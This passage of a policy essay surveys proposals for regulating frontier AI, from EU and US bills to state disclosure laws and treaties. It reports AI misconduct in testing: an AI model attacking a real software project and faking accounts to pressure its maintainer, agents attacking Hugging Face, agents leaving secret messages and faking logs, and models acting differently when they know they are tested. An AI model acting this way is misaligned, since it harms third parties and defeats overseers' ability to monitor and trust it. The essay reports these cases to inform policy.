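The most informative case comes from a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. During the test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved this way. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not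 make it attack less often. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

American politicians quickly took up these cases. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups cited the incidents as grounds for binding standards and compulsory independent evaluations. Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

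Critics could object that these incidents came from errors in the tests. Developers asked models to hack, told them that the targets were fake and then connected the models to real ones. The British institute had also turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so its test is weak evidence about how the version sold to customers would behave. On this view, developers should configure tests properly, which they already have strong reasons to do.

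The institute's replay counters much of this objection. If the model had attacked only because it believed the target was fake, it should have stopped when it learned the target was real. Anthropic's finding that its models ignored evidence about their surroundings supports the same conclusion. Four leading developers had such incidents within a few months, which suggests that mistakes in testing are common enough to warrant a regulator's attention.

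But the incidents are better evidence of careless containment and reckless models than of a high chance of catastrophe. A model that would attack a software project may be far from able to cause a $30 trillion loss. The incidents also reveal a difficulty with d. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but that their output more often stated that they were being tested. A reviewer who sees good behaviour from such a model cannot be sure it would behave as well outside the test.

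A check at release would not have prevented any of these break-ins either, because they happened during testing. The incidents therefore support checks that begin while a model is still inside the company. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed to add containment rules to a pending House bill after the Hugging Face attack.

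### Thresholds, safety cases and approval

Regulators must first decide which models the checks cover. A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the total compute before training begins. But as Ball pointed out, it can miss capable models and include ordinary ones as the technology improves. A capability threshold is closer to the concern. It might cover any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. However, the developer has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies, and a poor test will understate what the model can do. A regulator can combine the two by using compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what further duties apply.

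Once a model is covered, the regulator can ask for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer might argue that the model cannot cause the harm in question, or that it could but the controls around it would prevent this. The regulator then looks for flaws in the argument. A safety case can adapt to new models, whereas a fixed list of tests would soon go out of date and would encourage companies to focus on passing the tests rather than on safety. But a fixed list would be easier to enforce, and only a regulator with expert staff can judge a safety case well.

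Under pre-release approval, a developer may not proceed until the regulator accepts the evidence. Mark and Scher describe three American precedents. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through laboratory research, human trials, review and monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission to build a reactor and to run it. An AI regulator could similarly require approval to train a model, to give customers access to it over the internet and to publish its trained parameters, or weights.

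The nuclear precedent fits the testing incidents best because it requires a check before the dangerous object exists. The drug precedent is open to Lyons' objection that a language model, unlike a medicine, does not have fixed properties. A regulator can partly answer that objection by continuing its oversight after approval, as drug regulators do, but it would still know less about how a model will behave in a new situation than about how a medicine will.

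Approval also needs a regulator that can evaluate models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools allow. In the inequality, a deadline keeps t small, but it also makes d small if the evaluator is understaffed.

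The last instrument is the power to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The case for checking before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to build in a "kill switch", the ability to shut their models down fully. The governor vetoed it, and CSIS found no kill switch requirement in any of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Ted Lieu unveiled a federal kill switch bill, as *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* reports.

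### The European Union's duties for frontier models

The EU's AI Act is the most developed binding law of this kind outside China. It sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk, from banned uses such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses in fields such as employment and education, down to video games (Coringrato, 2025, *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Its duties for frontier models are separate and apply however the model is used.

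The EU AI Act's safety requirements cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, and the European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it considers the model comparably capable. This power partly addresses the complaint that fixed thresholds miss important models. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which inspired the thresholds in many American bills, set its own threshold ten times higher.

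A developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which experts try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

A code of practice fills in the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by about the time they release it. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Act itself does not require an outside evaluator.

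These duties are precautionary because a developer has to look for dangers and deal with them before anyone is hurt. But under the Act, the developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a frontier model, and largely judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The duties also apply to models that a company places on the European market, so they are less useful against dangers that arise while a developer is still testing a model privately.

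The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained these powers only in August 2026. For models that were already on sale when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

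In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). It did not postpone the duties for frontier models.

### American bills to block a release

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

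| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| **Control over release** | Every covered model needs approval | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
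| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. Schiff had begun to make the case for legislation in September with an essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and called the result a failure.

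The FRONTIER Act relies most on the companies' own plans. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praised the original version because it did not write detailed technical standards into law. Licensed private bodies would instead assess whether each very large developer has a framework adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. These bodies resemble the verifiers in California's new law, except that the largest developers could not decline the audit. King works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours rapid technological progress. King's support shows that some sceptics of heavy regulation will accept a compulsory check if private experts carry it out.

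The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest in several respects. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which addresses the weakness that the summer's incidents exposed. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

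That provision responds to a request from inside the industry. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement titled Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. They did not ask for the power to block a particular company's model, which companies have been less keen on.

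In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally even harder to stop a dangerous release. According to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware), the draft would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. CSIS found similar thresholds in all the current state bills it compared, so the bigger concession to developers is taking the power to act away from every other agency.

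The bills face legal obstacles as well as political ones. Mark and Scher expect American courts to require a new act of Congress before an agency can license AI models, because judges do not let agencies claim major powers that Congress has not clearly given them. Developers might also argue that requiring a licence to publish a model restricts free speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write but not a model's weights. Even if weights are protected, they think an approval system with proper procedures would probably survive a challenge. They are more worried that the ordinary regulatory process is too slow for AI.

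The SAFE AI Act has the same problem. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Any bill that Congress has not passed will also lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027, a month after Schiff introduced his, and the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, though Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

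## Positions between the two

Congress is still debating whether the government should be able to block the release of a model. California, New York and Illinois have already passed milder frontier AI laws that centre on disclosure, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but they do not need approval to release a model. Other proposals for a middle course would regulate companies instead of models, prepare the government to regulate later, or focus mainly on strengthening society's defences.

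### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would place duties on companies that spend heavily on AI research, regardless of their models' characteristics. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

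Their case starts from Ball's complaint that compute thresholds miss important models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reasoning models also do better when they use more compute to answer a question, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure.

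Even the amount of compute used to train a model is hard to define. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and a regulator has to decide whether that compute counts towards the threshold. States could decide differently, and companies would favour whichever counting method kept them below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability thresholds would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

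They compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Under their approach, a developer might regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it found in the systems it was training, storing or selling. With regular reports, nobody would have to decide when an updated model had become a new one.

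The proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some disclosure duties are justified now, but they say the same trigger could support anything up to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Someone who wants licensing could therefore accept their argument about whom to regulate.

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators can already treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious. The spread of dangerous abilities to cheaper models is a much bigger problem, and the two admit they have no very good answer. The threshold would still cover the companies where new dangers are likely to appear first.

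### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with Scott Singer and others, Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad policies, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers lack.

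AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which uses both kinds of trigger. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and reserves the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

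A large developer must also follow the framework it publishes, so a promise that used to be voluntary is now legally binding. But the developer writes the framework itself and has an obvious reason to keep it vague.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this, including the thresholds. The law firm Wiley describes the final version in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

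| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Time to report other critical incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protects staff who assess or manage critical risks | No protection in the act |
| **Who receives reports** | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting duties |

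Large developers will pay for New York's new office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This should make the office less dependent on the state budget.

Both bills lost their strongest provisions before becoming law. Legislators removed compulsory outside audits from each, and New York dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that the maximum penalty in SB 53 fell from $10 million. The final maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can incur it, while the EU can fine a developer 3% of its annual revenue. Illinois, however, kept a requirement for outside audits, CSIS found.

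The laws may also cover fewer companies than their sponsors intended. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between that figure and the EU's lower threshold. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so the actual number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP could be higher.

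### A first test of disclosure

The attack on Hugging Face was SB 53's first big test, and it did not lead to a report under the law. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, not of honesty, so the state's reading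 of its own law is at least debatable.

The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and gave outside investigators access. The company restricted them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

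OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Verification is weak too. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

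Europe has had similar trouble with definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear.

One missed incident does not make SB 53 a failure. The state's annual summaries of incident reports begin only in January 2027, and companies may already be more careful because they must follow their published frameworks. But a reporting duty that usually applies only after an injury is badly suited to gathering early evidence. The obvious fix for 2027 is to require developers to report serious near misses, including unauthorised access to outside systems during a test.

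### Radical optionality

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to technologies in general, including AI. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British commission in the 1900s whose main worry about motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. He advised governments to favour decisions they could easily correct.

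*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) applies similar thinking to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Winter and Bullock assume that it could arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict its dangers well, that its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that a capable regulator takes years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate.

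For the coming year, this would mean:

- confidential reports from developers to a federal agency, followed by independent audits
- federal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken
- a permanent legal basis and more money for CAISI, whose British counterpart has about ten times its funding
- better pay and faster hiring for technical experts, with a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency
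- detailed voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft

Reporting would be a very small burden for companies. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required roughly five firms to send the Commerce Department an email every few months, and the developers did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

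Critics might worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, so they do not ask for broader emergency powers, which a government could turn against its opponents. This leaves a gap in their plan, because a well-informed agency might recognise a dangerous model and still have to wait for Congress, which they note passed only 27 laws in 2023.

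Their suggested "if-then" rules could help fill it. A legislature would agree in advance that a particular finding, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, triggers a particular restriction. Companies would be free of the restriction until then, and officials would have less discretion to abuse. But legislators would have to describe the danger before they had seen it, which is the problem optionality was supposed to avoid.

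### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on controlling models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want governments to reform their institutions.

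Narayanan and Kapoor explained why such defences appeal in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and web browsers are better places to stop fraud. A government that followed this reasoning in 2027 might pay for software repairs at hospitals and water companies, and fund laboratories that can detect a new disease early.

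Resilience has an advantage over the other proposals because a repaired computer system resists attack whether the attacker uses an American model, a foreign one or an open-weight copy that no regulator can recall. Ball and Ramakrishnan also recommend massive investment in protecting infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread widely. They add that defenders will probably need frontier models, so the question of how to regulate those models would remain.

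The argument about pace is less reassuring for attacks, because a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take years to adopt AI or replace old software. Slow institutions delay defences as well as many of AI's benefits and some of its harms.

### Weak rules and the need for a warning

Michael Dickens, a writer on AI safety, wants an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (MichaelDickens, 2026), he asks whether milder laws are worth having in the meantime. He thinks they do little to prevent human extinction directly, because a safety test has only a small chance of catching a fatal flaw, and an AI capable of killing everyone could probably deceive its testers.

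Dickens sees more value in what weak rules make possible later. They can reveal frightening behaviour and give regulators the information they would need to enforce a ban. He considers whistleblower protections a benefit with almost no downside, but compulsory safety frameworks only a minor improvement because most frontier developers already publish one. The drawbacks include slower technological progress and time that campaigners could have spent on stronger laws.

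A weak law might also convince politicians that they have done enough. Dickens looked for evidence on whether small requests lead people to accept larger ones, and found a 1983 review of psychology experiments with mixed results. Recent American laws are probably a better guide. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because lawmakers in New York and Massachusetts cut their own bills back towards it soon after it passed. But Illinois went further, and members of Congress proposed much stronger measures after the summer's incidents, though those proposals may owe more to the incidents than to SB 53.

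Dickens concludes that weak rules are good but strong ones are much better. Winter and Bullock argue that even people who want strict rules should support their programme, because it has a realistic chance of passing. The two sides could agree on much of a bill for 2027 and still disagree about whether it is safe to postpone strict rules.

That depends on whether a warning comes in time. Suppose strict rules would cost K if a government imposed them now, and there is a chance p that they will prove necessary. If they are necessary and missing, the loss is L. A government that waits has a chance s of getting a warning and acting on it before the loss occurs, in which case it pays K later instead. Waiting is cheaper on average when

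p × (s × K + (1 − s) × L) < K

If p is 5% and L is 100 times K, waiting is better only if s is above about 81%. If L is 1,000 times K, s must be above 98%. If L is only ten times K, waiting is better even if no warning ever comes. The calculation favours strict rules because it assumes that they always work and that a government learns nothing from waiting that would make them cheaper or better. Even so, waiting requires a very reliable warning if the possible loss is extreme.

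Winter and Bullock's measures would all help raise s, but s depends on three events. A dangerous system must misbehave visibly before it can do irreparable harm, someone outside the company must find out, and officials must then act quickly. If each has a 90% chance, given that the previous one has happened, s is only about 73%.

The summer of 2026 gives some hope about the first step, because AI systems misbehaved while they were still weak enough for people to catch them. Gradual progress makes more such failures likely, but if developers train away the visible misbehaviour without removing its cause, later systems may give less warning. The other steps went less well. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by early December.

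## The case for binding international standards

Any of these bills, if passed by Congress, would cover developers in the United States and companies that sell models there. Dangerous models from elsewhere could still harm Americans, and people in other countries would still depend on rules made by legislators they cannot elect. Supporters of binding international standards want to solve both problems.

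*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and finds three common reasons for preferring international agreements to national rules. Harm from AI crosses borders, competition between states can lead them to neglect safety, and inspectors will probably need help from several countries because the supply chain for AI chips is global. The first two reasons imply that states acting alone will regulate too weakly, even if every government is honest and competent.

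### Costs that fall abroad

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A factory has little reason to stop polluting a river if the people it harms live downstream in another country. A government deciding whether to require a safety review of a frontier AI model is in a similar position, because its own economy gains most from a quick release while the whole world shares the risk.

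The earlier inequality for a safety review can show how much this matters. Suppose L is now the loss to the whole world, $100 trillion, which is a little less than a year of global output. The delay still costs $10 billion, all of it in the developer's home country. If that country would bear a share *a* of the loss, its government gains from requiring a review when

a × q × d × L > C × t

With d at 0.5, the world as a whole gains from a review if more than one model in 5,000 has a catastrophic defect. A country that would bear a quarter of the loss, roughly the American share of the world economy, gains only if more than one in 1,250 does. For a country that would bear 5%, the threshold is one in 250. So a government can serve its own citizens well and still skip reviews that would benefit the world as a whole.

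Judging by the same numbers, the externality cannot explain everything. The United States would bear so much of the loss from a global catastrophe that it should want fairly strict rules out of self-interest. If it chooses light ones, it is more likely because it thinks the danger is low or fears rivals. The externality matters more for the smaller countries to which a developer might move. Some of the harm from delay also falls on foreign customers, which makes the home government's choice less biased toward light rules. Many harms, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, stay mostly in the customer's own country and give no reason for a treaty.

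### Why a pledge may not be enough

A government that cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens might still refuse to hold its developers back if it expected a rival to go ahead. Suppose a country gains 3 from restraint when its rival also holds back, but loses 6 when the rival does not. Restraint is then better on average only if the chance that the rival will hold back, as the country judges it, is more than two-thirds.

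A pledge does little to raise confidence that other states will comply, because a government that intended to cheat would sign it too. Inspection can raise that confidence, since it lets an honest state produce evidence that a cheating state would struggle to fake. Supporters of a treaty therefore want obligations that are both mutual and checkable.

Checking compliance does not require a treaty, however. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors wide access to Iranian facilities, although the American government regarded it as a political commitment rather than a treaty. President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Legal force mainly makes leaving slower and harder, because a treaty may require notice and the national laws that carry it out stay in place until a legislature repeals them. But states still leave treaties, as the United States did in 2019 when, citing Russian violations,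 it left a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that had banned a whole class of their nuclear missiles indefinitely.

The argument also depends on governments preferring to stop together rather than win the AI race. A government that thinks the danger is small, as the White House seems to, has little reason to accept the burdens of a treaty, however good the inspections are.

### What exists in late 2026

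A week before the Security Council meeting, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from technology company leaders demanded urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. There is little law to build on, and Scholefield and colleagues note that many earlier initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

The main exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. By September 2025 it still had too few ratifications to bind anyone.

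The convention places few demands on frontier developers, even where it applies. Its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it covers public authorities and the companies that act for them. For other companies, a party may either apply the convention's duties or address the risks in another suitable way. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside its scope. The convention also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with the rights it protects. The break-ins of summer 2026 might fall within that last exception, but a state could easily argue otherwise.

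In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports may inform policy but may not prescribe it, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Neither deals with military AI, and neither can impose a duty on a state or a company.

In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The post compares the idea with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments created when nuclear technology showed the limits of national regulation. The IAEA's history offers some support for China's plan, because it shows that an organisation can be set up before limits are agreed. The agency opened in 1957, well before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation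 Treaty gave it its best-known task of checking that states without nuclear weapons do not build them. But membership alone would not stop any developer from training a model.

In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

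Two weeks later, António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). As UN secretary-general, he cannot require them to do so.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" as Britain's plan for its G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 does not make law, so Britain could end 2027 without a binding agreement or an AI statute of its own.

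### Shared tests, incident reports and red lines

The mildest binding proposals would turn the requests that Altman and Amodei made at the Security Council into duties. States would agree on common tests for dangerous capabilities and tell one another quickly about serious incidents. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a good model. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect the following month. It requires a party to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, but does not regulate how countries run their reactors. An AI convention could be similarly limited, although California's experience suggests that negotiators would need to define carefully which incidents must be reported.

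Common tests are harder, because evaluating models is still an immature science. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt can substantially alter a model's results, and that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work they discuss, argues that a model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help someone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests tests that would convince a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help.

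Red lines are agreed bans on particular uses or abilities. Amodei has proposed one on using AI to develop biological weapons. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates and other experts, meeting in July 2026, called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. Such bans are easier to negotiate because few governments would openly defend breaking them. But a word like "reckless" lets each government judge its own compliance. A ban on uses also does nothing about a model that gets out of its developer's control, since nobody would have chosen the forbidden use.

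### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues go further and propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could keep building models below an agreed amount of training compute. Developers of models above that threshold would have to pass audits of the model, the company's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

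The treaty is conditional because crossing the threshold triggers an audit, and development stops only if the audit finds an unacceptable risk. This should make it easier for a sceptical government to accept. If the White House is right that the danger is small, American companies would pay for some audits and carry on. But auditors would have to identify unacceptable risks with the same immature tests, and foreign officials could halt an American or Chinese company's most valuable project. Neither government is likely to grant that power soon.

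Supporters of a treaty disagree widely about how much computation should trigger scrutiny. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Some add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory, or nobody, could develop models. Under most proposals, the thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improve.

An early proposal for a ban has the lowest of these thresholds. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a ban on developing any system above an agreed amount of compute, with plans for emergencies and an international agency to enforce the treaty.

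### Banning superintelligence

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that no method in sight would let people keep control of AI vastly more capable than themselves, so better testing cannot solve the problem. Members of the treaty would prevent the development of superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone else from building it.

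Miotti thinks such a ban is enforceable for now because the supply chain is so narrow. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and one in the United States designs most of them. Satellites can spot the largest data centres. But Miotti expects algorithms and chips to improve until superintelligence might need too few resources for anyone to monitor, perhaps within a few years. In a September essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Winter and Bullock favour the opposite approach, but Miotti's makes sense if the last useful warning may already have come.

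Miotti finds nuclear non-proliferation encouraging because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but deterrence probably explains much of that. A better comparison is the number of countries that acquired the weapons, which is lower than many people once feared but higher than the treaty was meant to allow. If Miotti is right about the danger, a ban on superintelligence would have to work without a single failure.

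Any ban must also define what it prohibits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that Sanders' bill would outlaw traits that its sponsors say today's AI already has. A definition limited to AI that could overpower humanity avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because regulators could confirm that a system met it only after somebody had built it.

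### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft avoids the need to test for superintelligence by presuming that anyone who breaks its limits on training without authorisation is trying to build it. The treaty would therefore rely almost entirely on those limits.

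The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and expect American and Chinese pressure to bring most of them in.

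| Compute used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
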